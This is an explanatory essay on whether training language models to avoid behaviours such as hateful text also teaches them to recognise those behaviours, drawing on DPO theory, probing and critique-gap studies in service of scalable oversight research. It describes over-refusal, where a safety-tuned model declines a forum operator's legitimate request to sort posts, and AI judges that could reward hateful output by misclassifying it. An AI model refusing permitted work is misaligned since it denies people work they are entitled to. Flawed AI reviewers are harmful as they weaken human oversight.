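# Does training a model to avoid a behaviour teach it to recognise that behaviour?

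## What it means to avoid a behaviour and what it means to recognise it

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them not to do certain things, such as writing hateful text, helping with harmful requests or giving wrong answers. *Avoidance training* is any training meant to make a model produce a given behaviour less often. People also use these models to find the same behaviours in text written by a person or another model. *Recognition* means telling that a behaviour is present. A model that never writes hateful text may or may not be good at spotting it, depending largely on what "spotting" means.

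Suppose a developer trains a chat model until it stops writing hateful text on request. The operator of a discussion forum then asks the model which of a thousand posts are hateful. One post, which contains no slur, describes the families who have moved into a certain street as an infestation and suggests that somebody call the exterminator. The model gives the operator no usable answer for this post, and the failure could lie in any of four places.

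Recognition could lie in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. If these numbers differ systematically between hateful and harmless posts, the model has an *internal encoding* of hatefulness, whatever it outputs. If the infestation post and a complaint about actual rats produce nearly the same activations, no prompt will get the model to judge reliably which one is hateful.

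*Discrimination* is correctly saying, when asked, whether a text contains the behaviour, or ranking a text with it below one without it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) uses a typical test. The researchers show a model four worked examples and a new text, ask for "yes" or "no" on whether the new text is toxic, and compare the reply with human ratings, treating any rating above 2.5 as toxic. A model can rank texts correctly and still give a wrong verdict. For example, it might put the probability of "yes" at 30 per cent for the infestation post and 2 per cent for the rat complaint, which is the right order, but answer "no" to both. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the probabilities themselves, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues did in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

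*Critique* means saying where the behaviour is and what is wrong with it. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can check that in seconds. Given only the label "flawed", the reader would have to find the flaw, just as a forum moderator who sees only "hateful" beside a post has to work out what is hateful about it.

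The remaining element is *willingness to report*, which is whether the model carries out the analysis and states its verdict. Declining a request is a *refusal*, or an *over-refusal* if the request is legitimate, as the forum operator's plainly is. The model might be able to sort the posts and still reply that it cannot engage with hateful content. People do complain that safety-tuned models behave this way.

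A model that meets one of these grades doesn't necessarily meet the ones below it. The one exception is that a model whose verdicts beat chance must have something in its activations that tracks the right answer, because it computes its output from them. That something may be slurs rather than hate, in which case the model misses the infestation post. The converse fails, because information can be in the activations without affecting the answer. A model that can criticise bad texts also may not be able to pick them out. If it has to criticise every text, it may find a valid objection to the bad ones without being able to tell which texts needed one. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked separately whether an answer had flaws and what they were, and they called the differences between a model's abilities to produce, judge and criticise answers *generator–discriminator–critique gaps*.

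A model's willingness to report also affects its score, because a refusal can be counted as a mistake. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model with publicly available weights, treats refusals in two ways. For a biology test with free-form answers, Reflection AI had another model label the refusals, counting only explicit expressions of unwillingness, and reported accuracy with and without them. For three multiple-choice biology tests, it marked every reply that didn't match the reference answer as incorrect and did not report refusals separately. If the thousand posts were scored like those multiple-choice tests, a model that refused half of them would seem unable to recognise hate, even if it had refused exactly the hateful half and its refusals therefore identified the hateful posts correctly.

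So a result about one grade of recognition does not settle whether a model has another. The forum operator cannot tell whether the sorting will work from a study showing that hatefulness is easy to read from a model's activations.

### What signal the model receives

A *base model* is a model that has only been through pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. An *aligned model* is the same model after further training towards desired behaviour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole path from one to the other, with the data and the intermediate versions of the model open to anyone. The line between the two is not sharp, because the Olmo developers put instructions and worked reasoning into a late phase of base training to prepare the model for later training. A model can learn to avoid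 a behaviour at any stage, and the material it learns from differs greatly between stages.

The earliest point at which developers can intervene is the pretraining data, from which they can remove examples of unwanted content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered this data to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The two-stage version of their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two. A small text classifier then estimates the probability that each of the other documents is unsafe, and the filter removes those above a threshold. A separate program does all the sorting, and the model never sees the removed documents, so it gets no signal that they are bad.

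Hateful text is harder to filter out than virology. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can exhibit without knowing anything precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that whether a text is harmful also depends on context. A filter that removes text containing slurs will remove abuse, but it may also remove a court judgment that quotes the abuse to condemn it. A model could presumably have learned something about recognising hate from that judgment.

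Supervised fine-tuning on refusals works by imitation. In the usual set-up, described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), developers mix ordinary instructions and answers with toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the target reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. These pairs can be a small share of the data. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000 of the roughly 2.27 million supervised training prompts, or 4 per cent, come from safety datasets.

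What a model can learn about the behaviour depends on what the target replies contain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits them into a refusal statement and a rationale. A statement such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show the reason for refusing, while a rationale such as "That post would describe a group of people as vermin" is close to a worked example of critique. Reflection AI goes further and trains on whole passages of reasoning. A model given the company's safety policy writes several candidate passages and answers for each request. A judge model discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones, and another model rewrites the rest so that the reasoning no longer sounds like it is reciting the policy. Training then omits the policy. The data also include requests that look harmful but aren't. Without these, a model could fit the data by refusing every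 request that contains an alarming word.

*Preference training* supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one relatively more likely. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises

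$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made a response $y$, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy from before, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the copy. Each update pushes $y_w$ up and $y_l$ down, and pushes harder where the model's current ordering of the pair is wrong.

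Here, unlike in refusal training, the data can include the hateful response itself, as the worse of the two. This teaches the model to tell the responses apart, but only loosely. The formula depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can be satisfied even if both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one falls further. The two responses may also differ in many ways besides the behaviour. For the preference data of their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and each rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, including for safety prompts. The contrast is therefore between a strong model's work and a weak model's, and it does not necessarily isolate the harm.

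Rafailov and colleagues were aware from the start that avoiding a behaviour differs from recognising it. They want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but to write code like the better programmers in its training data. They picture training as selecting some behaviour from a much wider stock of knowledge. The formula contains no term that protects the rest of that knowledge, apart from the general pull towards the frozen copy.

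In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses and receives a score for each. For mathematics the score can come from a *verifier*, a program that compares the model's answer with the known correct one, so that training makes wrong answers rarer. Deciding whether a reply is acceptable requires a judge. Reflection AI uses another language model, which labels each reply as answering, refusing or pivoting (turning the conversation elsewhere). Refusing and pivoting pass if the request is harmful, and only answering passes if it is harmless. The model receives a single pass or fail for the whole reply, with no indication of which sentence earned it. Training of the Olmo 3 kind draws a group of responses to each prompt and discards the group if all of them score the same, since comparing them would teach the model nothing, so a model that already avoids the behaviour every time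 gets no further training on it.

Developers tend to combine these methods. Reflection AI, for example, filtered the pretraining data, trained one copy of the model on safety data with supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, and merged what that copy had learned with the skills of another. Comparing a base model with its aligned version therefore measures the combined effect of all the methods used, and often of much training unrelated to avoidance. Attributing a change in recognition to one method requires comparing intermediate versions of the model or running an experiment that varies one thing at a time.

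### Probes, directions and steering

To study internal encoding, researchers have to look at the model's activations rather than its answers. At each layer of the network, the activations for each token form a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors. For the forum, they would label some posts by hand, run them through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. If the probe then does well on new posts, the activations carry information about hatefulness, or about something that goes along with hatefulness in that set of posts. But the researchers supplied the labels, so the probe's success does not show that the model uses this information.

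A *direction* is a vector in activation space associated with a concept. A simple way to find a direction for hatefulness is to average the activations over hateful posts and subtract the average over harmless ones. This approach assumes that models represent many concepts as roughly straight lines in this space. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that some concepts have other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

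*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes it, while the model is running, to see how behaviour changes. In the notation of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), steering replaces a vector $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is the direction and $m$ sets the strength. Steering can show that a direction has an effect, which a probe cannot. If removing a direction makes the model write less hateful text, the direction affects production. To show that it affects recognition, researchers need to remove it while the model is sorting posts. The direction that best detects a concept also may not be the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) focuses on this distinction.

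### Why oversight depends on the answer

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) starts from the concern that AI agents are taking over programming, writing and data analysis, leaving people to check work that can look convincing even when it is flawed. Checking gets harder as the systems become more capable. The problem of supervising AI that may be better at the task than its supervisors is usually called *scalable oversight*, and one family of proposals uses more AI to help. An AI assistant points out a fault that the human reviewer would have missed, and the reviewer only has to confirm it. Saunders and colleagues give a reason to hope this works, which is that verifying a reported bug is easier than finding it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar programme at Google DeepMind, called amplified oversight, in which AI helps people check the facts in AI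 output.

The assistants in these plans are mostly aligned models that have had avoidance training, often against the same faults they are supposed to find. If avoidance training also teaches recognition, each improvement in a model's conduct makes it a better reviewer without separate training. If it has no effect on recognition, developers have to train and test reviewing separately, or rely on a *guard model*, a separate model trained to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. If it damages recognition, the best-behaved model may be the wrong choice of reviewer, even though it is the one people are most inclined to trust.

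Full oversight schemes of this sort are still mostly plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. But models already judge other models during training. At Reflection AI, one language model chooses which examples of reasoning a new model will imitate, and a language model also sets the safety reward in reinforcement learning. If that judge mistakes something like the infestation post for a harmless change of subject, the training rewards the model for writing it.

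## The arguments for and against expecting avoidance to bring recognition

A chat model refuses to write a hateful post about the families on a street but agrees to write an angry letter to the council about the rats there. The simplest reason to expect avoidance training to bring recognition is that the model must tell the two requests apart to treat them differently. This much follows logically, since replies that differ systematically between two kinds of request can only come from activations that also differ.

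The argument only works for a model that avoids the behaviour selectively. A model that refuses everything never writes hate, but it doesn't need to distinguish anything. Neither does a model that can't give advice on biological weapons because it never learned the relevant facts, like the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Even selective avoidance guarantees only that the model internally encodes some difference between the requests. That doesn't imply that it encodes the difference between the hateful and harmless posts among the forum operator's thousand finished ones, let alone that it would answer correctly when asked about them.

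### Finding, checking and producing

A more ambitious argument starts from the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, in one of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks, the model receives a logical formula made of short clauses and has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Finding such values can take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed set by going through the clauses. On this argument, a model that has learned to avoid wrong answers here has learned the hard part, so it should find checking easy.

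But "checking" can mean either confirming a reported error or finding one that nobody has reported. If somebody reports that the ninth clause of a formula fails, the reader only has to check that clause. Without a report, the reader has to go through the whole formula, and a long computer program doesn't even come with a list of clauses to go through. With AI assistance, the model has to find the errors. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned their models on critiques written by people, rather than counting on the models to pick up this skill as a by-product.

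The argument also assumes that avoiding the behaviour is difficult. That is true of wrong answers, since the only useful way to avoid them is to give right ones. But a model can avoid writing hate by writing anything else, including a very easy reply such as "I can't help with that". Being able to write that reply doesn't suggest that the model can sort the forum's posts.

### What the model already knows

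Pretraining data contain a lot of hateful text, along with objections to it and moderators' explanations for removing it. A model that predicts all of this well has probably learned something about what hate is before avoidance training begins. Avoidance training would then only have to connect an existing concept to a refusal.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide some evidence for this, though on a much easier concept. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree. They used the activations for these replies to compute a direction separating agreement from disagreement. When they paraphrased the replies, the direction still ranked about 97 per cent of the pairs correctly in base models, and all of them in models with further training. So the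 base models already had most of what they would need to judge agreement.

However, I find it hard to conclude from this that avoidance training *teaches* recognition, because the argument attributes recognition to pretraining. If the argument is right, an aligned model may recognise hate well, and so may its base model.

### How a model can avoid a behaviour without recognising it

A model that refuses to write a hateful post has only the request to go on, because the post doesn't exist yet, so nothing in refusal training requires it to judge a finished text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, makes this complaint about the company's earlier models. In its example, the reasoning model o3 received two requests for the same details of a circuit for setting off pyrotechnics. It supplied the numbers for the one that read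 like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asked outright how to light the material from a distance, so the wording must have made the difference.

OpenAI's newer method scores the finished reply. One reward model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the model in training receives $h \times s$. A clearly unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in the type of safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained with the new reward answered ambiguous requests more safely than the refusal-trained version, and was about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. That is good evidence that refusal training had failed to teach the model something about unsafe output. But the test compared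 only what the two models wrote, so it doesn't show whether either could have picked out the dangerous answer in somebody else's text.

A model may also learn a cruder distinction than its developers intended. If every hateful example contains slurs, the model can satisfy the training by avoiding slurs and learn nothing about the infestation post. In the Olmo 3 preference pairs, where a much smaller model wrote the rejected responses, the model might instead learn to avoid clumsy style. This is only a possibility until somebody tests it, and the best tests so far, described below, concern DPO.

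Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the model gets little feedback on things it rarely does. Suppose it writes something hateful in one of every thousand replies to a certain prompt, and training draws eight replies at a time. Fewer than 1 per cent of these groups will contain a hateful reply, and the rest teach the model nothing about hate. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected update from a prompt is close to zero if the rewards for the model's replies to it hardly vary. The result also holds for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Optimisers that rescale the updates don't solve the problem, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate.

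The model can learn from a borderline case like the infestation post only if it writes something similar and receives a bad score for it. This will rarely happen once it has almost stopped writing hate of any kind. The mathematics only describes the size of the updates, though, and it is an inference that small updates lead to poor recognition. A model might have learned a lot while the behaviour was still common, and developers can add harder prompts so that it still fails sometimes.

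### What the DPO loss rewards

Preference training avoids some of these problems, since the data can include the bad response next to the good one. If any avoidance training teaches discrimination, DPO looks like a good candidate. Its loss even has the form of a judging task. Rafailov and colleagues defined an *implicit reward* for each response,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

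which is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the frozen reference copy, and negative if training has made it less likely. In these terms, the DPO loss given earlier becomes, for a single pair,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the usual loss for a classifier that predicts which of two responses people preferred. A small example shows what we can and can't learn from this classifier.

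Let β be 0.1, and suppose the reference model gives the good response a probability of 0.001 and the bad one a probability of 0.01. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac12$, or about 0.693. Suppose training then changes the probabilities to 0.002 and 0.005. The good response is now twice as likely, so its implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.069. The bad response is half as likely, so its implicit reward is about −0.069. The difference between the two rewards is about 0.139, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.139)$, or about 0.626.

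| | Good response | Bad response | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.001 | 0.01 | Bad |
| Probability after training | 0.002 | 0.005 | Bad |
| Implicit reward after training | 0.069 | −0.069 | Good |

The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still two and a half times as likely to write the bad response as the good one. The loss would have been the same if both probabilities had fallen, to 0.0008 for the good response and 0.002 for the bad one.

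Researchers compute both of these rankings from token probabilities, not from the model's answers to questions. They get a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and the implicit reward by comparing the response's probability under two models. If the forum operator asks "Is this post hateful?", the reply depends on how likely the model is to continue that prompt with "yes", and the DPO loss contains no term for this. Training on the pair may well change the answer, because the same network produces both the answer and the response probabilities, but the loss doesn't guarantee the direction or size of the change.

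*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what the loss does guarantee. It measures how often training raises the probability of the preferred response *relative to the other one*, compared with the reference model. If the loss is close to the lowest value any predictor could reach, this measure is also close to its best possible value. For example, a loss within 0.02 of the minimum puts the measure within 20 percentage points of its best possible value. The worked example counts as a success by this measure, since the good response went from a tenth as likely as the bad one to two-fifths as likely.

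Wills and colleagues also find that DPO cannot fit some sets of preferences, however large the model's capacity, because it gives each response a single score and compares the scores. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the scores imply that about 84 per cent prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75 per cent, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though most people still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C.

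### Preference rankings in trained models

The gap between the two rankings was large in practice. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, and preferred responses tend to be longer, so they also reported a version that corrects for length.

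They tested several well-known open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat from Meta, Gemma 7B IT from Google, and the DPO-trained models Zephyr and Tulu 2. On a common set of preference data, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, ranking accuracy was between 40 and 42 per cent without the length correction and 53 or 54 per cent with it.

Chen and colleagues then worked out how well these models would have done after perfect training. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer the good response, the ideal result of either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback is

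$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the worked example, the reference model's ratio is 0.1 and the exponent is 10. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the good response, the bracket comes to about 58, and perfect training makes the good response nearly six times as likely as the bad one. If only 55 per cent prefer it, the bracket comes to about 7.4, and the bad response remains more likely even after perfect training. The ideal model therefore makes some mistakes, but the real models still fell short of it by 19 to 59 percentage points, taking the median ideal value over a range of settings for β.

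Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless replies and tracked how they ranked individual pairs of replies during training. In Pythia 2.8B, the model whose results they present in most detail, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the right order by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss fell mostly because training widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

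They also derived how far the loss must fall before the model's preference within a given pair switches. If $c$ is the log of the reference model's preference for the bad response, the loss must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked example $c$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, so the threshold is about 0.585, and training had stopped at 0.626. The gap is small in this example, but the log ratio between two responses of several hundred tokens can be far larger than 2.3, because each response's probability is a product of several hundred numbers. At a log ratio of 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

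The low accuracies support only limited conclusions. Chen and colleagues present ranking accuracy as a way to study training, not as a measure of how good a model is, and they ran their training experiments on a single dataset. They suggest that poor rankings could cause problems when models judge other models' responses, but a model that judges by answering a question doesn't use these rankings. I think their result on response quality is more informative. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred Pythia's replies over a baseline. Early in DPO training, this win rate rose together with ranking accuracy, but later it fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore get better at ranking other people's responses while its own get worse.

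Later theory largely supports this account. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, whereas developers want agreement with human preferences. The paper describes a region where the loss has fallen but the bad response is still more likely, which is where the worked example ends up. Yang and colleagues argue that models can get stuck there because the updates weaken as training proceeds. This seems overstated for mild errors. In the worked example, the factor that scales the update would fall only from 0.5 to 0.44 by the time the good response became the more likely one. At a log ratio of 50, it would fall below 0.01, which makes getting stuck seem quite likely.

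Uneven data can reverse a ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy model with three possible responses, worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and a single adjustable number that raises the probability of the 1-point response as it lowers that of the 2-point response. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO makes the best response the most likely, at 0.48. If 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the 1-point and 0-point responses, DPO raises the probability of the 1-point response to fit those comparisons, which makes the best response the least likely, at 0.21. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the conflict is much weaker. Still, the example shows that what DPO teaches about one pair can depend on how often other pairs appear in the data.

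### Whether the implicit reward is a good judge

DPO trains the implicit reward rather than the raw probabilities, so the recognition may be in the implicit reward, which the forum operator could compute for each post. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with an explicit reward model, which has an added output layer that produces a score. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On examples from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90 per cent of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy fell short by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most, a consistent but modest deficit.

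In the agreement experiment by Razin and colleagues, both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward model got only about 2 per cent right. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward model had learned to score the paraphrased replies that disagreed above those that agreed.

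This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one at each position in a reply. If training makes one way of agreeing more likely, it takes probability from other words that would fit there, and many of these are other ways of agreeing. An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores the activations for the whole reply, which are similar for replies with similar meanings. This result is the clearest test of the worry about coarse cues. If the same thing happened with hate, training a model on pairs in which the bad response is full of slurs could raise the implicit reward of the infestation post rather than lower it.

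I expect the effect to be less extreme in ordinary training, which uses far more varied data than eight handwritten replies. When Razin and colleagues trained on a large chat dataset, the implicit reward still tended to do worse than the explicit one on paraphrased and translated responses. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new topics for both. The implicit reward therefore seems to have more trouble with unfamiliar wording than with unfamiliar subject matter.

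Razin and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward does worse because the same model has to produce good responses as well as judge them. They trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the good route visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but simple to check. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward model, yet the model could not produce a single correct route. A model can therefore judge responses that it cannot produce. The forum operator's question is different, because it asks whether a model that has learned what not to produce can also judge.

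### Whether the model's answers agree with its implicit reward

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a model's implicit reward with its prompted verdict. In the training scheme it studies, a model writes several responses, scores them when prompted to act as a judge, and is then trained with DPO on its own scores. The scheme is intended to make the model a better judge as its behaviour improves. In each of three rounds on Mistral 7B, a small open model, the implicit reward and the prompted verdict disagreed on between 48 and 52 per cent of response pairs.

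The prompted judge and the implicit reward disagreed about half the time partly because the judge was practically guessing. When Zhou and colleagues tested it against a standard set of labelled pairs, it was right only about 50 per cent of the time. A stronger starting model, already tuned to follow instructions, reached about 60 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show that DPO makes a competent judge disagree with its implicit reward. It does show that three rounds of DPO failed to turn a poor judge into a good one, even though the model had seen 2,000 examples of judging beforehand and the implicit reward was more accurate than the judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is partly because the DPO rounds didn't train judging directly.

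They then added a loss term that penalises the model when its prompted verdict and its implicit reward disagree, and ran DPO only on pairs where the two agreed. Agreement rose over the rounds, and the verdicts on which both agreed became more accurate than under the original scheme. The model's replies also improved, with its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rising from about 11 to 25 per cent. At least in this small model, behaviour and judgement had to be trained to agree.

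## Models that produce, judge and criticise the same work

A model's behaviour doesn't always match its judgement, so researchers need a way to measure both on the same work. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI devised one in 2022. They considered the reverse question, whether a model that understands the flaws in its own answers could have avoided them. They wrote that perhaps it could, but since checking is often easier than producing, they thought it might still find mistakes that it couldn't help making.

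### One model for every task

Saunders and colleagues took pretrained models at five levels of capability and trained each to imitate written examples of several tasks at once. The main task was to summarise what a passage says about one topic, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these summaries. Each model also learned to say whether a summary has flaws, critique it, judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and improve the summary. Because each model did all the tasks, a gap between two of its abilities couldn't come from differences in knowledge between models.

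Summaries have no answer key, so the team added four tasks whose answers a program can check: adding two six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (the 3-SAT problem described earlier), putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. For each task, the team trained a model first on 100,000 worked solutions, then on 100,000 verdicts, half of them on wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers.

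To test whether the critiques helped, the team asked contractors to look for flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. Those who had the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. Because they may have accepted some bad critiques, the team also had writers plant a subtle flaw and record what it was. Readers found it 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without. The writers judged about the same share of the readers' critiques to be valid in both cases, 71 and 73 per cent, so false alarms don't explain the increase. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but readers also found more of the serious ones.

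In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Saunders and colleagues report that larger models wrote summaries with fewer flaws, and that the remaining flaws were harder to criticise. Even so, larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often than smaller models' critiques of theirs. According to the paper, increasing model size improved critique writing more than summary writing. This trend was less clear on the tasks with an answer key, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

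### How to compare producing, judging and criticising

Summaries are rated for quality, while verdicts are marked right or wrong, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared the abilities by how much each would improve the model's answers.

The researchers call the average quality of the model's answers $G$, for generation. To measure discrimination, $D$, they have the model write two answers to the same question and estimate the probability that each contains a flaw. They keep the answer with the lower probability, and $D$ is the average quality of the answers they keep. To measure critique, $C$, they have the model write two answers and a critique of each. A person, or a program on tasks with an answer key, checks how serious each critique is, counting an unhelpful one as the least serious. The researchers keep the answer with the less serious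 critique, and $C$ is the average quality of the answers kept this way. For example, if one critique correctly points out that a summary has the wrong setting and the other only objects to a clumsy phrase, they keep the summary with the clumsy phrase.

The generator–discriminator gap is $D - G$, the generator–critique gap is $C - G$, and the critique–discrimination gap is $D - C$. If the critique–discrimination gap is positive, the model is better at identifying the worse answer than at saying what is wrong with it.

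Asking a model to choose between two answers to the same question is a better test of whether it recognises flaws than asking it to judge answers to different questions. When the questions differ, a model can do well by noticing which ones are hard, since answers to hard questions usually have flaws. That doesn't help when both answers are to the same question.

One way to express quality is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against a single ordinary answer from the same model. $G$ is then 50 per cent by definition, and $D$ and $C$ can't exceed 75 per cent, however good the model's judgement is. Call the better of the two answers A and the worse one B, and suppose the ordinary answer is equally likely to be either. A perfect picker always submits A. In half the comparisons the opponent is B, and A wins. In the other half the opponent is A itself, and the tie counts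 as half a win. The win rate is therefore 50 + 25 = 75 per cent.

With $N$ answers to choose from, the same reasoning gives a maximum win rate of $1 - \frac{1}{2N}$, or 87.5 per cent for four answers. With two answers, the win rate ranges from 50 per cent for a picker that guesses to 75 per cent for one with perfect judgement. A picker that chooses the better answer in three out of four pairs wins 62.5 per cent of the time.

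When an answer can only be right or wrong, there is less room still, because both answers in a pair may be right. The win rate is then

$$\frac{1 + \text{accuracy after picking} - \text{accuracy before picking}}{2}.$$

Suppose a model adds correctly 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. If it answers each problem twice, both answers will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one would therefore reach an accuracy of 99 per cent, but a win rate of only 54.5 per cent. So a small gap can result from the model rarely making mistakes rather than from poor judgement.

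### Where criticism fell behind judgement

Judging and criticising both improved on the average answer on every task a model could do at all. The gap between the two depended on the task.

| Task | What a valid critique has to name | Judging minus criticising |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw that a reader accepts | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that fails | Positive |
| Addition | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
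| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |
| Alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |

A negative gap looks odd, because a model that can identify the wrong digit should also be able to identify the answer as wrong. Saunders and colleagues suspect that their measurement is responsible, because $C$ includes outside help. The model has to criticise every answer, so it may guess that the third digit should be 7 even when its confidence is low. The program then checks the guess, counting it towards $C$ if it is right and discarding it if it is wrong. The model's verdicts get no such check before they count towards $D$.

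They expected the gap to turn positive if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they didn't test this on the tasks with negative gaps. They also suggested that criticising might really be better than judging, because writing out a critique gives the model a chance to reason before it decides. On reading comprehension, criticising was close to perfect, and the hard part was knowing when an answer needed a critique.

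On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. They also mention the less interesting possibility that a model might recognise a particular contractor's writing style and associate it with flawed summaries. It would then judge well without having detected any flaw it could put in a critique. The forum operator's model could do the same with hateful posts if the people who write them tended to share a style.

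In a further test, the model had to choose, without human help, between an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. It did better when it estimated directly whether each summary had flaws than when it wrote many critiques and scored the best of them. Results improved with more critiques but levelled off below those from direct estimates.

The training data for the summary task contained about 31,000 verdicts and 15,000 critiques, against 6,200 summaries, so these models are weak evidence about whether a model learns to judge as a by-product of other training. The comparison with *InstructGPT*, an earlier kind of OpenAI model trained on human feedback to follow instructions, is more relevant. Saunders and colleagues tested an InstructGPT model that was built from the same pretrained model as their best critic but had no training on their task. Its critiques were helpful surprisingly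 often, though less often than those of the trained critic, which did worse than people. Saunders and colleagues didn't test the pretrained model by itself, so the InstructGPT model's skill may have come from pretraining.

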